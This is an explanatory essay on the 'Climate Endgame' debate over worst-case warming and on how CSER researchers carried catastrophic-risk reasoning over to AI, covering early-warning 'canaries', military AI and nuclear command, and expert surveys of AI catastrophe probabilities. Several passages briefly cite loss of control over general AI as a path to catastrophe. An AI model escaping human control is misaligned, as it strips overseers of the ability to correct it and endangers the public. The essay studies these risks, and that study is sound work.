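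Burgess and colleagues also argue that warming on the SSP2-4.5 path would be far from ruinous on average, citing projected losses of about 2% to 15% of world output in 2100. Even in SSP3, the storyline with the slowest growth, income per person more than doubles in most countries, so a 15% loss would still leave people about 1.7 times as rich as now. Kemp and colleagues reply that economic models of climate damage have well-known flaws and that climate policy is better understood as insurance. They could have added that the growth projections in these storylines leave out climate damage by design, so they can't be evidence that damage won't interrupt growth.

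### Five layers

In their reply, Kemp and colleagues accuse Burgess and colleagues of confusing high-end warming with catastrophe. They write that modest warming could also be catastrophic, because the outcome depends on five layers: emissions, the Earth system's response, the impacts, the fragility of societies, and how people react. If the layers are independent and each has a 99% chance of turning out non-catastrophic, they argue, there is still a 5% chance of catastrophe.

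The arithmetic is correct if the failure of any one layer is enough to cause a catastrophe. The chance that all five hold is 0.99⁵, or 95.1%, which leaves a 4.9% chance that at least one fails. Pielke calls the figure a simple maths mistake and says that the chances of failure should be multiplied, which gives 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. That is correct if all five layers must fail. The two sides disagree about how many layers must fail to cause a catastrophe, and neither argues for its assumption.

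| What a catastrophe requires | Chance if the layers are independent | Chance if the layers always fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Failure in any one layer | 4.9% | 1% |
| Failure in at least two layers | About 0.1% | 1% |
| Failure in all five layers | 0.00000001% | 1% |

One bad layer isn't always enough to cause a catastrophe. Enormous emissions would kill far fewer people if the climate turned out to be insensitive to them and societies coped well. But a famine on the scale of a global catastrophe doesn't require five separate one-in-a-hundred accidents either. Ordinary emissions combined with a very fragile food system might cause one.

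The reply mentions in passing that the layers are not independent, as if this made the risk higher. If each layer has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails can't exceed 5%, and it drops to 1% if they always fail together. Dependence is a much bigger problem for Pielke's number, the chance that all the layers fail, which it can raise from one in ten billion to 1%, a factor of 100 million. Multiplying the chances as if they were unrelated is the wrong method for a risk cascade. None of these numbers estimates the real danger, because Kemp and colleagues assumed the 99% success rate for each layer.

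### Fear as a pretext, and fear as a burden

"Climate Endgame" argues that knowing the worst cases "can compel action", as the idea of nuclear winter did in 1983, when scientists warned that smoke from burning cities could darken and chill the planet. Pielke disputes the example, quoting the historian Lawrence Badash, who wrote that the Reagan administration adopted the idea and presented its own arms build-up as the way to prevent such a disaster. Kemp and colleagues credit nuclear winter with helping grassroots and international disarmament efforts, which could be true even if Badash is right about the White House. The University of Hamburg's *Climate Matters* blog argues that it was a tactical error to say that worst cases can compel action. According to the blog, climate scientists find the call for research fairly uncontroversial, but the talk of galvanising people revived an old quarrel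 about whether fear or hope works better.

Anyone who argues that catastrophic warnings do good should also address the harm they can do. Burgess and colleagues give several historical examples. Mistaken forecasts of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilisation and abortion in several countries, including up to 100 million coerced abortions under China's one-child policy. Fascist movements have used environmental fears to argue for eugenics and against immigration. In 2021 Sri Lanka's government, worried about pollution, abruptly banned synthetic fertilisers and pesticides, which helped cause an agricultural crisis.

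Sri Lanka is an example of rash policy more than of apocalyptic forecasting. Overpopulation is a much better example of the danger of such forecasting, and it should worry anyone who publishes frightening projections, although the overpopulation projections were wrong and governments acted on them as if they were certain. Kemp and colleagues answer that democracies need honest accounts of risk, that false reassurance also leads to dangerous policy, and that open deliberation protects against coercion. The last point is only partly reassuring, because a government inclined to coercion can use the research without deliberating openly.

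Burgess and colleagues also suggest that "climate catastrophism" may be harming young people's mental health. In an international survey, 45% of young people said that thoughts about climate change negatively affected their daily lives, and 40% were hesitant to have children. But the survey measured distress about climate change in general, so it can't show how much of that distress comes from talk of extinction and how much from floods and heatwaves in the news.

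Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga (2022) worry in *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game* that the research agenda could make climate change look unsolvable, and that people who feel hopeless may do nothing. They would prioritize communities of roughly 10,000 to a million people, which are small enough for trust and large enough to make a difference. Their plan includes a public database of local risks and resources, simulation games for schools and local governments, and direct support for local projects. They think this would do more for humanity's resilience than another IPCC report.

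Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Bhowmik et al*, see no conflict between the two agendas and no strong evidence that discussing extreme risks causes fatalism. Reviews that compare hopeful and fearful messages give mixed results. They point out that one of the studies Bhowmik and colleagues cite found that worry was the best single predictor of support for climate policy, ahead of hope. That finding doesn't settle the matter, because people who worry about the climate may support climate policy without ever having read about human extinction, and a message that worries one reader may make another give up. The evidence on both sides is about publicity, though, and researchers can study famine under 3 °C of warming without using an alarming word like "endgame" in the title.

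### Older research and a different institution

Kelman (2022), in *Connecting disciplines and decades*, objects that disaster researchers have studied rare, terrible events for decades and that "Climate Endgame" hardly cites them. Examples of this research include Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), on how small failures combine into disasters in complex systems, and work on how organisations such as aircraft carriers keep dangerous operations safe. Both are directly relevant to systemic risk. Kelman also mentions research finding that everyday disasters tend to affect people more over the long term than rare catastrophes do. That finding matters for deciding where to spend money, but the reply doesn't address it.

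In *Reply to Kelman*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) accept that the subject has older roots and add other examples, such as the statistics of extreme values, which mathematicians developed in the 1920s. They say that "Climate Endgame" never aimed to catalogue the literature. They argue that climate researchers rarely apply these ideas, and that few scholars in any field look at extinction. This claim of neglect is narrower and more defensible, because it concedes that the tools exist. Kelman also calls the use of "tipping points" in "Climate Endgame" uncritical and cites a study that failed to find ecological thresholds in field data. Kemp and colleagues reject this criticism, citing a published response to that study.

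In the last letter, *Designing extreme climate change scenarios for anticipatory governance*, the law professors Ruhl and Craig (2022) proposed an independent government science body, similar to the US Geological Survey, to assess extreme climate risks. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Ruhl and Craig*, conceded that the IPCC is slow and that its need for consensus makes extreme risks hard to assess. They still preferred the IPCC, because other countries might not trust a body that belongs to one government. Later events support them. In January 2026 the US government announced that it was leaving the IPCC, and a US agency for extreme climate risks would probably not have been safe either.

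Kemp and colleagues object more strongly to developing unpopular measures, such as forced relocation, outside democratic control. They argue that large schemes run by experts often backfire, and that such choices depend on values as well as technical knowledge. They also say that most of the letters agreed on the need for democratic responses, which overstates the agreement. Bhowmik and colleagues call for deliberative democracy and Burgess and colleagues warn against despotism, but Kelman doesn't discuss the question. There is a good case for planning ahead, even for measures that nobody wants. A government that has never thought about moving a city may do it badly and under emergency powers, which is the danger Kemp and colleagues describe. Planning in public would address much of the concern on both sides.

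### What had changed by 2026

Burgess and colleagues have largely won the argument about SSP5-8.5. Van Vuuren, O’Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, judged its emissions implausible and designed a lower top scenario, meant to be "as high as plausible", by which they mean having a non-negligible likelihood. They call this a subjective judgement and attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They also judge plausibility on the assumption that climate change does no damage, since other researchers will use the results to model damage separately. They acknowledge that this assumption matters most for the hottest scenarios.

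The new scenarios also address two of Kemp's complaints. In most of them, modellers will feed in emissions instead of a fixed concentration of carbon dioxide, so the models can include the carbon that forests and soils release as they warm. Extensions to 2500 address the usual cutoff at 2100, which, according to the reply to Burgess and colleagues, hides long-term warming. The old best case is gone too, since preliminary estimates in IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7* show that warming in the lowest scenario no longer stays below 1.5 °C throughout the century.

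In May 2026 President Trump wrote "good riddance" to the old scenario in social media posts whose claims Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2026) calls false. The IPCC then explained in a statement that it had not written the new scenario paper and did not own any of the scenarios, old or new. The episode gives some support to the warning against overstatement. Scientists had kept using an extreme scenario for years after others questioned it, and its retirement made it easy for a hostile politician to attack them.

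The IPCC has not agreed to produce the special report that Kemp and colleagues wanted, or the proposed report on tipping points that they had hoped to widen. Its only special report in the current cycle is on cities, a subject it chose in the previous cycle, and is due for approval in March 2027. But in February 2025 its member governments agreed on outlines for the seventh assessment, and the volume on physical science is to include a chapter on abrupt changes, tipping points and low-likelihood, high-impact events. That chapter will cover parts of the Earth system, such as ice sheets and ocean currents, but not how many people might die if they changed.

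## How did CSER researchers apply the reasoning to AI?

CSER doesn't appear to have published an AI counterpart to "Climate Endgame" that sets out a research agenda for the worst outcomes. The clearest link is a framework for global catastrophic risk that twelve researchers, including Kemp and Ó hÉigeartaigh, published in 2025. They cite "Climate Endgame" but discuss AI in only a few sentences. CSER researchers' more detailed work on AI either came earlier or grew out of other debates.

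### What the 2025 framework took from "Climate Endgame"

The twelve authors cite "Climate Endgame" for the idea of latent risk and for their reference point for a global catastrophe, the death of 10% of humanity. They mainly object to lists that treat a danger, such as asteroids or AI, as the whole risk. How many people a danger kills also depends on the society it strikes, so they divide the risk into four components.

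| Component | Meaning | What the framework says about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | An event or process that could directly cause harm | Commercial and geopolitical competition drives the building of ever more powerful models |
| Amplification | The process by which harm grows far beyond the direct impact | AI could destabilise societies and economies, or worsen biological and nuclear dangers, well before general AI exists |
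| Vulnerability | The features of a system that determine how much harm a hazard does | Wider use of AI in farming will deepen people's dependence on technology |
| Latent risk | Dormant risk, as in "Climate Endgame" | Nothing specific |

The researchers explain the hazard mostly by incentives. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals and makes the world only slightly safer, so every company may keep going even if all of them would prefer a slower pace. Kemp puts more of the blame on particular actors, and argued in 2021 that a few "agents of doom" endanger everyone else in pursuit of power and profit. The framework repeats this argument and adds that only a handful of companies lead in AI. Kemp's book *Goliath's Curse* (2025), a history of societal collapse, also connects modern dangers, including AI, with concentrated power. The two explanations are compatible. The small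 number of companies also makes regulation easier, and the framework mentions access to computing power as a promising place to intervene.

The claim about amplification is closest to the reasoning in "Climate Endgame", in which modest warming could cause a catastrophe if societies were fragile enough. Similarly, an AI system could contribute to a catastrophe without being general AI, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. This is plausible, but the authors cite other researchers for it and don't explain how, say, economic upheaval would lead to mass death.

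The researchers explain vulnerability with a borrowed thought experiment about a hundred ladders leaning against a wall. Tying the ladders together makes them less likely to fall, but if they fall, they all fall at once. Similarly, farms that relied on the same AI system might have fewer bad harvests in ordinary years, but a single fault might make them all fail together.

The authors took latent risk more directly from Kemp's work than any other concept, but they never apply it to AI, though they easily could. For example, if farmers relied on AI for a generation and forgot how to manage without it, the lost skills would do no harm until a war or a cyberattack shut the systems down. The authors come close to this when they write that losing simpler alternatives to complex technology makes a collapse harder to recover from. The documented borrowing is therefore limited to a threshold and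 some vocabulary, and it includes no estimate of how likely an AI catastrophe is.

### Early warning signs

The "tail risk treaty" that Kemp and colleagues suggested for the climate would depend on early-warning signs of abrupt change. In *Artificial Canaries* (2021), published eighteen months before "Climate Endgame", Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone proposed a way to find such signs for AI. Whittlestone worked at CSER, and Cremer was affiliated with both CSER and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They thank Kemp for comments on their drafts, so he knew the work, but they can't have taken the idea from the later paper.

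They named the signs after the canaries that miners used to detect bad air. The method has three steps:

1. Researchers ask experts what currently holds AI back, and turn each limitation into a milestone. They ask people about what they know from daily work, so a machine-learning researcher describes the limits of current methods and a psychologist describes human abilities that machines lack.
2. The experts draw a map of the milestones, with an arrow from A to B if progress on A would allow progress on B.
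3. They look for milestones with many outgoing arrows, and for bottlenecks that block the way to an important later milestone. These are the canaries.

Cremer and Whittlestone tried this method on AI that could match an average adult on the abilities needed for economically relevant work. They took the milestones from interviews with 25 experts and drew the arrows between them themselves. In their map, handling abstract concepts leads to reasoning about things that can't be observed, which leads to reasoning about causes. They picked out three possible canaries, one of which was "flexible memory", the ability to store knowledge and reuse it. They expected flexible memory to make several other abilities possible, such as learning continually and revising old interpretations in light of new information.

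In a second, hypothetical example, people who run online political campaigns tell researchers that voters stop chatting once they realise they are talking to a bot. In that case, better language processing would make manipulation cheaper, and regulators could watch for progress in the relevant skills.

Cremer and Whittlestone point out that surveys asking experts for a date or a probability can't show which experts are right, why they disagree or what would change their minds. A map at least exposes the reasoning to criticism. But deciding whether a system has flexible memory takes judgement, unlike measuring the thickness of an ice sheet. AI could also reach the end point by a route that nobody drew, and then no canary would give a warning. Cremer and Whittlestone accept that the maps will be uncertain and prefer false alarms to missed warnings. This is a much less demanding form of precaution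 than minimax, which could mean abandoning a technology, because a false alarm only wastes some monitoring and public discussion.

### Military AI

CSER's 2018 classification included weaponised AI among its eight scenarios but didn't examine how it might kill people on a global scale. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) examined this while at CSER, in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*. They set the threshold for a global catastrophe at one million deaths across several regions, within minutes to several years. "Climate Endgame" requires 800 million deaths, so an event that counts as a global catastrophe in the AI paper may fall far short of one in "Climate Endgame".

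They first considered swarms of autonomous armed drones. They cite an estimate that an attack with 100,000 casualties would cost $40 million, if each drone costs $100, half of them fail, and delivery doubles the price. At that rate, a million deaths would take two million drones and $400 million, which a large country could easily afford. Maas and colleagues doubted that anyone could make enough of them soon. A 2019 forecast was for worldwide purchases of only about 2,000 attack drones over the following decade, although people bought around five million consumer drones in 2020 alone. The argument about production is much weaker now, because Ukraine's government reported making well over a million drones in 2024, though human pilots steered most of them. Their other reason for doubt, that countries wanting to kill on that scale already have nuclear weapons, has held up better.

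Maas and colleagues were more worried about what AI might do to the control of those nuclear weapons. They describe six ways in which it could make nuclear war more likely:

- A government could let AI choose targets or authorise launches, though few seem interested in doing so.
- Faster fighting could leave leaders less time to think.
- AI could fail in supporting systems, such as power grids. They credit this concern to Avin, lead author of the 2018 classification, and Amadae, now CSER's director.
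- AI-generated disinformation could mislead decision-makers.
- Attackers could use AI to hack the command systems.
- Military AI could upset the wider balance between nuclear powers.

Several of these could combine. Suppose a third party uses AI to hack one country's early-warning system during a crisis. If that country blames its rival and has only minutes to decide, it may fire first. AI kills nobody directly in this scenario, and nearly all the deaths come from weapons that have existed for decades. "Climate Endgame" gives warming a similar role in its risk cascades. The resemblance is even closer where Maas and colleagues imagine drones attacking a programme to cool the planet and causing termination shock, which follows a nuclear war in Kemp's imagined path to extinction. But their chapter grew out of debates about weapons, and a shared example doesn't show that they took their reasoning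 from climate research. Their proposed directions for further research on military AI are the closest that CSER's AI work comes to the agenda in "Climate Endgame", and they cover only one use of the technology.

### Dissent from within

Kemp has also been one of the field's sharpest critics. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) agreed that studying global catastrophes was vital, but argued that existing methods for studying existential risk were not yet fit for purpose and might even increase harm.

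One objection in the 2024 version concerns the values behind what Cremer and Kemp describe as the dominant "techno-utopian approach", which defines existential risk as the loss of an enormous amount of future value. That definition depends on contested ideas, such as transhumanism (the view that people should use technology to transcend human limits) and longtermism (the view that the far future matters enormously). Cremer and Kemp argue that most people don't share these ideas, so researchers who use the definition shouldn't claim to speak for humanity. They add that the definition suits the interests of elites who contribute to the danger.

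The criticism also applies to Ó hÉigeartaigh's definition of existential risk, which depends partly on humanity's potential to flourish. For AI, the choice of definition can change what counts as an existential catastrophe. Someone who expects advanced AI to create vast numbers of happy future lives might include a permanent halt to its development, even if nobody died, whereas someone who counts only deaths would not.

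Cremer and Kemp also worried about what governments might do, since almost any emergency power can seem justified if extinction is at stake. They proposed keeping the ethics of extinction separate from the study of how it might happen, adopting newer methods of risk assessment, bringing a wider range of people into the field, and making its policy advice more democratic. "Climate Endgame" followed some of this advice eight months later by avoiding the term "existential risk" and calling for open deliberation.

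### Can the climate argument transfer to AI?

Climate scientists can base their estimates of extreme warming partly on physics and partly on past climates. AI researchers have no comparable basis for estimating probabilities. Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2025 review of what could cause human extinction illustrates the difference, although it cites "Climate Endgame" only on climate change. Astronomers have tracked about 95% of the asteroids wider than a kilometre, so they can estimate the chance of one hitting the Earth in the coming century at about 1 in 120,000. For AI, Ó hÉigeartaigh describes three paths to catastrophe (military use, faster development of other dangerous technologies, and loss of control over general AI) but can offer only expert opinion on their likelihood. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 38% and 51% gave advanced AI at least a 10% chance of causing extinction or something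 equally bad. The share depended on how the question was framed, which suggests that the answers are not a reliable measure of the risk.

CSER researchers had warned about such numbers before. In *An analysis and evaluation of methods currently used to quantify the likelihood of existential hazards*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) found that people in the field often relied on poorly made estimates even when better ones existed.

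The contrast with climate change is only partial, though. Physics can help estimate the chance of 4 °C of warming, but it can't give the chance that 4 °C leads to famines and wars that kill a tenth of humanity. Kemp and colleagues had no probability distribution for that, only historical examples, plausible chains of events and judgement, which is roughly what researchers have for AI. The climate argument about fragile societies therefore applies to AI too, although the argument based on the tail of the temperature distribution doesn't.

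The complaint that worst cases are neglected is also hard to apply to AI. In 2023 many leading technologists signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The International AI Safety Report, AI's nearest equivalent to the IPCC's assessments, covers dangers from biased algorithms to a catastrophic loss of control, as Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) note in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Its 2026 edition describes wide disagreement among experts about loss of control and doesn't settle on a probability. The report gives the worst case a prominent place, unlike the climate assessments that Kemp criticised, but readers still can't tell how much weight to give that case.

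### What 272 experts said

Many AI experts don't consider catastrophe a tail event. Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Ó hÉigeartaigh is one of the paper's many authors, most of whom contributed as participants. For each risk in their area of expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was over the next five years. They did this once assuming that no one would take additional measures against AI risks and once assuming "pragmatic", cost-effective measures.

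| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe, no new measures | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

Without new measures, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. According to Saeri and colleagues, a chance that high would be intolerable under many risk management frameworks.

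The researchers counted an outcome as a catastrophe if it caused more than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion, or a comparable harm to something intangible such as democracy. A loss of $100 billion is about a thousandth of the world's yearly output, and natural disasters cost more than that in a typical year. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some AI risks already cost more than that each year. The survey doesn't separate a 10% chance of a million deaths, which would be intolerable, from a 10% chance of losing $100 billion, which is a much more ordinary problem.

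Forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of 800 million deaths, the same as in "Climate Endgame", produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. By that standard, AI catastrophe is still a tail event, at least in the near term. The different threshold may not explain the whole gap, because the tournaments also asked different people. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists tend to assign higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do, and that people worried about AI may be more likely to answer a survey about its risks.

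The averages also hide disagreement, which was greatest about the worst outcomes. If a fifth of a panel gave a catastrophe an 80% chance and the rest gave it 7%, the average would be 21.6%. That is almost the same as the top figure in the table, but nobody on the panel would have given that estimate.

The 24 risks also can't be combined into a total, because they aren't independent. The categories overlap, since an AI system that helped someone make a bioweapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and one event could set off another. Saeri and colleagues therefore warn against treating 18 of the risks as independent, each with a 10% chance, and calculating an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. Multiplication failed for much the same reason in the dispute over Kemp's five layers.

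### Should governments use these numbers?

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and an astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from a physical model. Extinction from AI has no past cases and no accepted model, so forecasters can rely only on personal judgement. Nobody can check that judgement against a forecaster's record, because skill at forecasting elections doesn't show skill at forecasting unprecedented events.

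The objection is persuasive against anyone who treats the 21.5% as a measurement. It is much weaker against the 2025 framework, which places global catastrophic risk under deep uncertainty. The framework recommends adaptable institutions and greater resilience, neither of which depends on a precise estimate. Kapoor and Narayanan likewise favour policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible. Better protection of nuclear command systems against hacking, for example, would be worthwhile even if AI never improved again.

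The disagreement matters more for expensive measures, such as halting the development of more powerful AI. Deep uncertainty alone can't justify a halt, because people can be unsure that a risk is small without knowing that it is large. Minimax can't settle the matter either, because extinction, for example from an engineered pandemic, would remain possible with or without a halt. Someone who favours a halt has to argue that it would make catastrophe less likely overall, after counting any dangers that better AI might have helped to prevent. That is still a claim about probability, but people may be able to defend it by comparing the risk with and without a halt, even when they can't put a number on either.
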